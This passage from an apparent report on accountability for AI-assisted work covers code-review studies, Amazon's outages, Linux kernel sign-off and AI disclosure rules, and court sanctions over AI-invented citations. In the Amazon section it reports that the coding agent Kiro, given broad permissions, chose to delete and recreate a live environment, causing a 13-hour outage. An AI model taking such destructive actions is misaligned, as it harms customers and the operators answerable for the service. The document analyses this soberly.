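| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent code gets more independent review than human code depends on how one classifies the 40.1 percent of agent changes reviewed only by the person who invoked the agent. If the agent is considered the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and 65.5 percent of agent changes had independent review, compared with 48 percent of human changes. If the agent is considered a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the figure for agent changes falls to 25.4 percent.

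Both ways of counting have some merit. People who invoke an agent did not write the code, so they may spot slips they would overlook in their own. They also know what they wanted better than any outside reviewer does. But they are poorly placed to find a mistake in the request itself. Someone who forgot about fortnightly pay when describing the payslip task will probably forget it again when reviewing the result. A second person can catch errors like this that the first might miss even when reading more carefully.

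Unlike the housing officer, who does not choose which letters to produce, a programmer who uses an agent chooses the task and can usually break it into smaller pieces or not use the agent at all. This matters for responsibility because, if the code turns out to be too long to check, the programmer had some part in making it so long.

### Longer changes and fewer comments per line

The third study covers the projects closest to AI research. Bodkin and colleagues, who want independent auditors to test whether developers understand their own code, examined 2,135 public code repositories on GitHub from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted the inline comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of code in merged changes that someone other than the author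 had reviewed.

By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the others. The changes had also become much longer, so the drop does not by itself show that reviewers were paying much less attention. Bodkin and colleagues give the total lines and the number of reviewed changes, which can be used to calculate the comments per change.

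| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no sign of AI | June 2026, signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

A reviewer of a typical AI-assisted change in June 2026 left about 24 percent fewer comments than a reviewer in early 2024, close to the 22 percent fall that Yu and colleagues found. The change also contained more than twice as much code, which accounts for most of the fall in comments per line.

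Longer changes are not necessarily harder to review, because the line counts include automatically generated files, which people seldom read closely. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, a reviewer who leaves slightly fewer comments on twice as much of it has probably either read it less closely or found cleaner code. As in the study of the 400 reviewers, comment counts can't show which.

Some of the changes with "no sign of AI" must also contain AI-written code, because the researchers could identify AI use only from traces, such as a tool's name in the record of a change, and many tools leave none. They found traces in 17 percent of pull requests by the end, and they treat this as a minimum. The overlap between the AI and non-AI groups may partly explain why the comment rate fell in both.

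The researchers set aside 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter and called them fleet operators. These accounts produced 5 percent of merged changes in early 2024 and 15 percent in spring 2026. Over the same period, the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20 percent in June. The researchers classified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run older automation that doesn't involve AI agents.

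### Why the studies seem to disagree

Agarwal and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but the two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests because the studies measured different things.

| | Yu and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Bodkin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January to July 2025 | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 | Early 2024, then October 2025 to June 2026 |
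| Projects | Public, at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) | Public, at least 10 stars, with agent and human authors | Public, from organisations that work on AI |
| Main measure | Verdicts and comments of repeat reviewers | Whether any human reviewed a merged change | Comments per thousand lines |
| Does checking one's own change count as review? | Not addressed | Yes, in the fall to 12% | No |

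Changes that nobody reviewed are missing from both the data on the 400 reviewers and the comment rates of Bodkin and colleagues, who counted comments only on reviewed changes. More changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter, and the first may cause the second. If a project starts to require approval for every agent change but keeps the same number of reviewers, each change will get less of their time. The share of unreviewed changes would fall to zero even if reviewers approved the additional changes without checking them.

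Weighting accounts for more of the disagreement. Suppose one project merges 1,000 changes and reviews 90 percent of them, while another merges ten and reviews one. The review rate is 89 percent if every change counts equally, but 50 percent if each project counts equally.

Some of the findings depend on whether changes are pooled or averaged across repositories. When Bodkin and colleagues pooled all changes from June 2026, another person had reviewed 71 percent of those with signs of AI and 79 percent of those without. When they averaged across repositories, giving more weight to those with more regular contributors, both figures were 78 percent. With that weighting, the fleet operators' review rate was between 37 and 45 percent in early 2024 and 44 percent in June 2026, so their pooled fall to 20 percent probably comes from a few repositories with a very large number of changes. The fall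 in comments per line is more robust, since it also appears among the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). The reviewers may have been more careful with the AI-generated code, or it may have had more problems.

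Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 44 percent would block it, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. They also relied less on tests and more on working through the critical cases themselves (55 against 29 percent). This is the right response to the payslip problem, but it takes much longer than looking at test results.

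Those answers are hard to reconcile with changes that merge in a third of the time and attract fewer comments. Survey respondents may be more careful than most, or may have described how they would like to review. Agents may also get simpler tasks, which would justify faster approval.

Lack of time is the most likely reason for a gap between how people intend to review code and how they actually review it. One programmer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues describes an engineer reviewing 200 AI-written pull requests in a sprint, a planning period that often lasts two weeks. Another says a careful review takes 45 minutes. At that rate, 200 reviews would take 150 hours, but two working weeks have only 80. Even if the engineer did nothing else, they could carefully review only about 107 pull requests and would have to skim almost half or approve them unread.

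Reviewers also have more code to read. Among the regular contributors whom Bodkin and colleagues tracked, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183 percent between early 2024 and spring 2026. A team whose output grew that much would need nearly three times as many hours to read all of it as closely as before. Some of those hours might come from the time that agents save on writing, unless managers use that time to ask for more code.

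## Who answers for AI-assisted code at Amazon and in the Linux kernel

When a bad change gets past review and breaks something, people argue about whose mistake it was. Amazon had this argument in public twice in early 2026 and blamed user error both times. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, have tried to define in advance what a person is responsible for when they sign a change.

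### The December disruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working for customers in one region, in mainland China. In February the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee described the outages involving AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

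In a correction published on 20 February, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions given to any person or program acting under it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It added that no customer had asked about the interruption and that services such as computing and storage had kept running. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the correction that Kiro had deleted the environment.

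Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon seems to be disputing which division it happened in.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. If the newspaper's sources are right, the role allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to delete. The service would have stayed up if either had been different. Each side has a reason to stress its own half of the story. The sources are anonymous employees, some of whom may dislike the tools, and Amazon sells AI agents to its AWS customers.

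### The March outages and the disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. The longest, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment". On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reviewed the outages at a weekly meeting. Press reports and Amazon's account differ on much of what followed.

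| | Press reports, from internal documents | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meeting | A "deep dive" into what had gone wrong | A routine weekly review |
| The part AI played | "GenAI-assisted changes" were a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| The response | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No new approval requirement |

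The line about "GenAI-assisted changes" was removed from the document before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Roytburg (2026) reports this, along with Amazon's objections, in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Someone may have deleted the line because it was wrong or embarrassing. Amazon's denial covers the outages of a single week, while the deleted line described a pattern over several months. The two could both be accurate, so the denial doesn't settle why the line was deleted.

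Amazon said in its second correction, published on 11 March, that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless classed the cause as unrelated to AI and said its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the approval rule as already in force, but Amazon says it does not exist. In CNBC's report, Treadwell described a narrower plan to add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. The accounts may conflict because Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but this is a guess.

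If Amazon did adopt the broad version, its value would depend on how many changes each senior engineer had to approve. A senior engineer covering five colleagues who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day would have 20 changes to review daily. At 45 minutes each, one programmer's estimate for a careful review, that would take 15 hours. Most approvals would be a formality, and the senior engineer would become answerable for code that somebody else requested and a machine wrote. Limiting the extra checks to the most critical systems would be far more feasible.

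### What "user error" leaves out

"User error" may correctly describe what happened just before each failure, but it explains much less about why the mistake was possible or why it did so much damage.

Amazon has not identified who configured the role in December. If the engineer who started Kiro also granted it those permissions, some responsibility comes from that choice. If another team set up the role, the engineer may not have known what Kiro could do with it. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon says the permissions were broader than expected, which suggests that at least one person involved did not know what Kiro could do.

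Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't make it equally likely. An engineer who knows that customers are using a service will usually hesitate before deleting the environment it runs in, and may ask a colleague first. Because of this caution, a company can get away with loose permissions for years. When it gives an agent the same permissions, it can no longer count on that caution, so it may need to tighten them.

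Managers also decided how fast Amazon's engineers should adopt AI tools. Roytburg reports that the company had been pushing engineers to use them, and that it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. No published evidence connects the job cuts or any output target to these failures. But Treadwell conceded in the note that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, so engineers had no complete set of safe procedures to follow.

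Particle.news reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Either someone approved the deletion, or someone had let Kiro act without approval. It is not publicly known which happened, and this matters for assigning blame. Someone who approved a clear request to delete a live environment would deserve some of the blame, but someone who approved a vague request after dozens of others that afternoon would deserve less.

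The engineer in March could, in principle, have checked the AI tool's advice, but finding the wiki page behind it and realising that the page was out of date might have taken longer than the task itself. Whoever maintained the page could have protected every later reader by correcting or deleting it. By Amazon's account, its systems let the mistake spread too far, so the company was responsible for the size of the outage, even though the engineer's error set it off.

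Amazon's remedies fit this reading better than the label does. After December it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live production systems, and after March it updated its internal guidance. Requiring a person to sign off on access is sensible because a list of permissions is short and one good decision about it limits everything the agent does afterwards, whereas a person approving each action has to keep up with the agent. The reviewer still has to consider what an agent might do with the permissions, as well as whether the engineer needs them.

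Amazon named no individual in either correction, so "user error" is a moral crumple zone in which no one can be identified. The explanation has protected the tools' reputation and, as far as is publicly known, has not damaged any particular engineer's.

### What a kernel sign-off certifies

Contributors to the Linux kernel send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. The maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel accepts or rejects each patch, and accepted patches pass up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Every patch must have a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. By adding this line, the person agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the project adopted in 2004 after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code.

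The signer certifies that one of three things is true:

- They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- They based it on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable licence allowing them to submit the modified version.
- Someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

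Signers also accept that the contribution and their sign-off will stay on the public record. The certificate covers their right to submit the code, but not whether the code works, whether it is secure, or whether they have read it. Maintainers add their own sign-off when they pass a patch on, so a patch can collect several sign-offs without anyone having certified that it is correct.

Developers often take the signature to mean more than the certificate says. In a July 2025 discussion of AI tools, Williams (2025) wrote that authors who had signed the certificate were responsible for debugging whatever went wrong at any stage. This fairly describes what kernel developers expect of one another, but the expectation comes from custom and other project rules.

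AI makes even the narrow promise harder to keep. Developers know where the code they write by hand came from, but they can't easily tell whether a language model has reproduced code from a project with an incompatible licence. Checking could require searching a large part of the world's published code, so the signer vouches for an origin they have little means of verifying.

### The kernel's rules for AI

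At their 2025 summit in Tokyo, kernel maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, agreed to document this rule but did not promise to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Torvalds merged the resulting document in February 2026, and it was released with kernel version 7.0.

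The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The policy therefore adds a duty to examine the code, which the certificate does not require. The original version also asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

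| Line in the patch | Who adds it | What it tells others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed-off-by | The submitter, then each maintainer who passes the patch on | That the person has the right to submit the code |
| Reviewed-by | Someone who has examined the patch | That they believe it is sound, without any guarantee |
| Assisted-by (until October 2026) | The submitter | Which AI tool helped |

In the kernel, "full responsibility" mostly means being answerable for the code rather than liable for it. The submitter has to explain the code, fix it when it breaks, and accept that other developers will trust them less if they can't. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows, so a company that loses money because of a kernel bug would generally struggle to recover it from the person who signed the patch.

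The policy of systemd, another widely used Linux project, is more explicit. The kernel developer Christian Brauner reproduced it in a July 2026 message that Maiolino (2026) quotes with approval. Under the policy, contributors must be able to explain why they did things a particular way, and people who can't show that they understand their code may be excluded from the project. Maintainers can test that understanding by asking about a patch and seeing whether the answer makes sense, but they can't observe how carefully someone read the patch before signing it.

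The kernel's document now also contains a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and write and test a fix. It must state plainly what it could not test, and it may never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. A maintainer can run a reproducer in minutes, but it can take hours to decide from a plausible description whether a bug is real. The procedure therefore moves much of the work of checking from the maintainer to the person who chose to use the AI.

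### The dispute over disclosure

The Assisted-by line lasted about eight months. On 1 July 2026, Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and reviewers little information. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming them. Developers could find all the patches a model had helped with if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet was unsure whether this would ever prove useful.

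The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement. Layton's patch (2026) would have deleted a passage warning contributors that failing to disclose AI use "may impede the acceptance of your work". He objected that many people left the disclosure line out anyway. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered that the project should get people to comply, since all he wanted was a "signal" that someone had used a language model (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Others in the same thread (2026) said they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently.

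Some developers wanted to know how a contributor had used the AI, which seems the more useful question for a reviewer. One suggested a range of labels, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The weakness of this scheme was that nobody would choose the last label. Laurent Pinchart described disclosure as a "trust-based system" in which a person caught breaking that trust would face serious consequences. Stoakes (2026) replied that a lot of people had bad motives. On 22 July, Corbet was still looking for a consensus on the shorter line, and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

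Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that by October, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the nearly finished version 7.3, or about 10 percent, had the line disclosing AI use. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. If AI had helped with half of all patches, 44 percent of those without the line would still be AI-assisted, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from its absence.

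At their summit in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and Levin posted the change the next day. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The current documentation no longer mentions the line, but the submitter's four duties remain. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and at the summit they suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

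A cover letter reaches the reviewer when it is most useful, but it isn't part of the code's permanent record. A critical blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), complains that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether a language model introduced them. That is a real loss in principle, but the disclosure line was missing from most AI-assisted patches, so searching for it would have been badly misleading. Amazon's statement that none of its March incidents involved AI-written code depends on a similar record, and outsiders can't tell how complete that record is.

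### A patch that Torvalds signed

Torvalds dismissed the idea of restricting AI tools and wrote that he expects people to "understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use. The same week, he submitted a ten-patch series. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he had run the benchmarks. Reviewers found a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations overlap, and he handed the work to another developer. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) collects the reports.

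Race conditions are easy to miss, and expert programmers also introduce them by hand, so this is weak evidence about AI. It does show the limits of requiring people to understand their own code. Few people are better placed than Torvalds to understand a kernel patch, and other reviewers still found an error in it. The kernel relies on reviewers being free to object, even to Torvalds.

Some of this second look is now automated. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for using Meta's language models, with several models reading each patch to filter out invented problems. A bot can catch errors that a tired maintainer would miss, but it can't be held responsible for them, so patches still carry people's names.

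### The same signature under different conditions

Asking a volunteer to take full responsibility is fairly reasonable. Suppose a hobbyist asks an agent for a kernel patch, doesn't understand the result and signs it anyway. Nobody would have penalised them for keeping the patch to themselves, asking for a smaller change or spending another month reading. If the patch breaks something, the harm results from the signer's free choice, and they knew the most important fact, that they did not understand the code.

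An engineer at a company may have none of those options. Managers choose the tools, the deadlines and often the permissions, and an engineer who holds back a change because nobody has had time to read it may look unproductive while colleagues are losing their jobs. An engineer who knowingly gives an agent the power to delete a live service has still made a bad choice under almost any deadline. But if Amazon told its engineers to take full responsibility for AI-generated code while setting a pace at which they couldn't read it, that instruction would shift blame away from the people with the most control.

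Companies pay many kernel developers, so the contrast is not simply between volunteers and employees. Levin works at Nvidia, and several people in the July discussion sign their messages with their employer's name. A paid contributor may have targets too. But the maintainer who accepts or rejects the patch usually doesn't answer to the contributor's manager, and can let it wait. Under the rule that Amazon denies, a senior engineer would have worked for the same company that wanted the change released.

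That freedom is also under strain. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, his 8 November announcement of a test version, Torvalds (2026) noted that it followed the largest first test release ever, and that AI-driven fixes had become so common that he would stop remarking on them. In one part of the kernel, fixes were reportedly arriving faster than new bug reports, but he thought most other areas had not reached that point. Maintainers can refuse a patch they have no time to read, but each refusal may leave a real bug unfixed.

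## Lawyers who sign AI-drafted court filings

A lawyer who signs a court filing in the United States certifies, among other things, that they have looked into whether its legal arguments are sound. A kernel developer's signature certifies much less, covering the right to submit a patch but not whether the patch works. Courts have enforced the lawyer's duty even against lawyers who did not know that a colleague had used AI.

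### What the signature certifies

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires at least one lawyer to sign nearly every paper filed for a client in a federal civil case. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. The lawyer does not guarantee that the arguments will succeed, but one who checked nothing can face sanctions for a false citation, even if they honestly believed it.

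The lawyer can't pass this duty to anyone else. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). The lawyer Ray LeFlore had signed papers claiming that someone forged his client's signature on film contracts. The trial judge found that he had not investigated the claim properly and fined his law firm $100,000. The Supreme Court held that, under the rule at the time, a judge could punish the lawyer who signed but not the firm. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the signer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners", because the signature means that the signer has applied their own judgement. By the same reasoning, the signer presumably can't leave the checking to a chatbot.

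Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought lawyers might take more care if their firms were also at risk, and that firms would then monitor them better. A 1993 amendment moved the rule towards his view. A firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and the signer's own duty remains. Unlike most sign-off rules, Rule 11 therefore puts some responsibility on the organisation that sets the conditions of review.

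In practice, lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means, according to Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

### What the American Bar Association asks of lawyers who use AI

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own professional rules, but most of those rules follow the association's model. Under the opinion, how much lawyers must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may check its summaries of some contracts by hand and, if those are accurate, need not read all the others.

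The opinion requires more of lawyers when they file documents in court. Before submitting AI output to a court, they must review it and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority (earlier decisions that bind the court). Those in charge of a firm must set clear policies on AI and train people to follow them.

The opinion also allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. This gives them some reason to review carefully, whereas at Cigna each extra minute of review cost the company money. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee is closer to Cigna's position.

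A commentary in the National Law Review criticises the opinion for suggesting that past experience with a tool can justify less checking. Vendors keep updating their models, and the opinion calls the tools "a rapidly moving target", so a tool that was accurate last week may not be accurate today. The objection is sound, since participants in the heart-sound experiment did worse because they relied on an accuracy figure that no longer applied. Testing a new sample after each update would largely solve the problem, if the vendor announces its updates.

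### Two firms and one outline

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous case, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. He was not admitted to the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. Both lawyers at first defended the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

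In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer and sought documents that the insurer said were privileged. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to settle that dispute. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the text. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that the outline came from AI and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

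Wilner could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers about them. The same day, K&L Gates sent a new version of the filing without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, the firm thanked him for catching the two errors and did not mention AI. He learned about the AI only when he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct amounted to bad faith. He threw out the briefs, denied their request for documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. But he punished no individual lawyer. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and accepted that their apologies were sincere. Lacey lost the chance to get the documents, although Wilner acknowledged that she had done nothing wrong.

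The lawyers at K&L Gates had two chances to find the errors. When they first filed, they had no particular reason to suspect their colleague's outline, though they still had a duty to check it. After Wilner's email, they knew that two citations were bad and should have checked the other 25. Wilner thought the second filing was perhaps the worst part, and that seems right.

### A partner's additions that nobody checked

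In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added five false citations without checking them. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had skimmed one motion and approved it within about fifteen minutes, but had not read the other. The prisoner's lawyers discovered that the citations were false.

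Cranford had time to check the citations, since he received Reeves's changes to the second motion about 37 hours before he filed it. He said he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added, and Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to. Each of the three assumed that someone else had checked them or that nobody needed to.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Her reasons differed from one lawyer to the next:

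- Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and his firm's policy, and had not checked a single citation.
- Cranford had signed without making any effort to find out whether the motions were true, when even a spot check would have exposed the problem.
- Lunsford had let his name go on both motions, had not checked them or asked anyone else to, and had tried to get out of the hearing when the court demanded an explanation.

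Two other lawyers' names were on the motions, and Manasco released both without punishment. One had been copied on the emails but had done no work on the drafts, and nothing suggested that he had let anyone use his signature. Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. So in her court, a lawyer whose name was printed under a motion could be punished only if they had taken part or had let someone use their name.

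She also released Butler Snow because it had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the errors were discovered, the firm paid another firm to review its lawyers' earlier work. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones.

This was generous to the firm, Butler Snow. Its policy covered the use of ChatGPT, but the false citations reached the court because junior lawyers did not check what partners sent them. At the hearing, the firm's general counsel admitted that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must do so. Butler Snow had even said it would accept a modest sanction. Rule 11 would have made the firm share responsibility by default, but the rule doesn't apply to motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). Manasco had to rely on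 the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she found neither in the firm's own conduct.

Manasco thought fines had plainly failed to deter lawyers, since there were so many cases to cite. But the number of cases would also have grown because more lawyers were using AI and more opponents were looking for errors, so it does not show that fines are useless. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach*, ask whether such harsh penalties are justified when fake citations usually do little substantive harm, and want courts to separate recklessness from honest mistakes. Butler Snow similarly pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points, which Manasco called "a stroke of pure luck".

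Wilner's experience also suggests that invented authorities can do more harm than is apparent. He found the brief in *Lacey* persuasive, or at least intriguing, and wrote that he had almost included its invented authorities in one of his orders.

### How other courts have treated signers

Manasco cited two cases in which courts punished signers who knew nothing about the AI. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), lawyers had let a colleague use their signatures and did not receive the motions before he filed them. The court fined them because they could not delegate the duty to make sure the law supported the filing. In *Versant Funding v. Teras* (2025), a court sanctioned a local lawyer who had filed a response that an out-of-state lawyer had drafted with AI.

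A more recent decision went the other way. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities. The judge sanctioned only two of them, for $3,000. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. The judge still found him in breach, so lack of time seems to have affected the penalty rather than the duty. (Whether a penalty is fair to someone who truly could not check is a further question.)

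Large firms with elaborate safeguards make the same mistakes. On 18 April 2026, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion the firm had filed in the Prince Global Holdings case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports about 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases.

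The firm required two training modules on AI and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to Dietderich, the people who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and the firm's separate citation review then missed the errors. That review also missed other errors that seem to have come at least partly from people. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the problem. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its other filings in the matter and found no more errors that it attributed to AI. News reports that week mentioned an apology but no sanction.

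England's High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI, and the court did not accept her explanation of where the cases came from. In the other, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the client had done the legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor had submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court said it was odd for a lawyer to rely on his client for legal research. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start proceedings for contempt of court.

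The judgment also dealt with the responsibility of people who had not signed the filings. Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that guidance on AI was not enough by itself, and that leaders of the profession, such as managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, must take practical and effective measures to make sure that lawyers follow it. In future cases of this kind, the court would ask whether they had done so. By that standard, Butler Snow's email of June 2023 would not have been enough, and the court would also have asked whether anyone checked partners' citations.

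| Case | Who used AI | Who was penalised | Who was not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mata* | A colleague of the signer | User, signer and firm | |
| *Lacey* | A lawyer at another firm | Both firms | All individual lawyers |
| *Johnson* | A supervising partner | User, signer and head of group | Firm, and two lawyers who were named but not involved |
| *Wadsworth* | A colleague of the signers | User and signers | |
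| Sullivan & Cromwell | Someone at the firm | Nobody, as of late April 2026 | |
| *Al-Haroun* | The client | Solicitor, by referral to the regulator | |

Nearly all of these courts held the signer responsible for false citations, whether or not the signer knew about the AI. They agreed much less about whether the firm was responsible too. The firms had to pay in *Lacey*, but in *Johnson*, decided within three months of it, the court punished the individual lawyers instead.

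Penalties also vary widely. Manasco listed earlier fines of $500 to $5,000. In a Massachusetts insurance case described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that another lawyer received case-terminating sanctions and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

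### When the signer is a judge

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions that contained serious errors. Lawyers in a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey had told Judge Julien Neals that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order blocking a state law on diversity programmes had named parties and quoted witness statements that were not part of the case.

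Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges what had happened and published their replies in October. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said his draft had gone out before its usual review. Neals then put his AI policy in writing. Wingate began requiring that a second clerk review drafts and that the cited cases be printed and attached.

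These are the same failures as in *Johnson*, but the consequences were very different. Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties, not judges. The main safeguards against a judge's error are a request to correct it and an appeal, and both depend on the losing side noticing the error. A judge's signature also has more effect than a lawyer's. A false citation in a brief has to get past an opponent and a judge before it does much damage, but an order takes effect when the judge issues it, and other courts may rely on it.

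### What the count of cases leaves out

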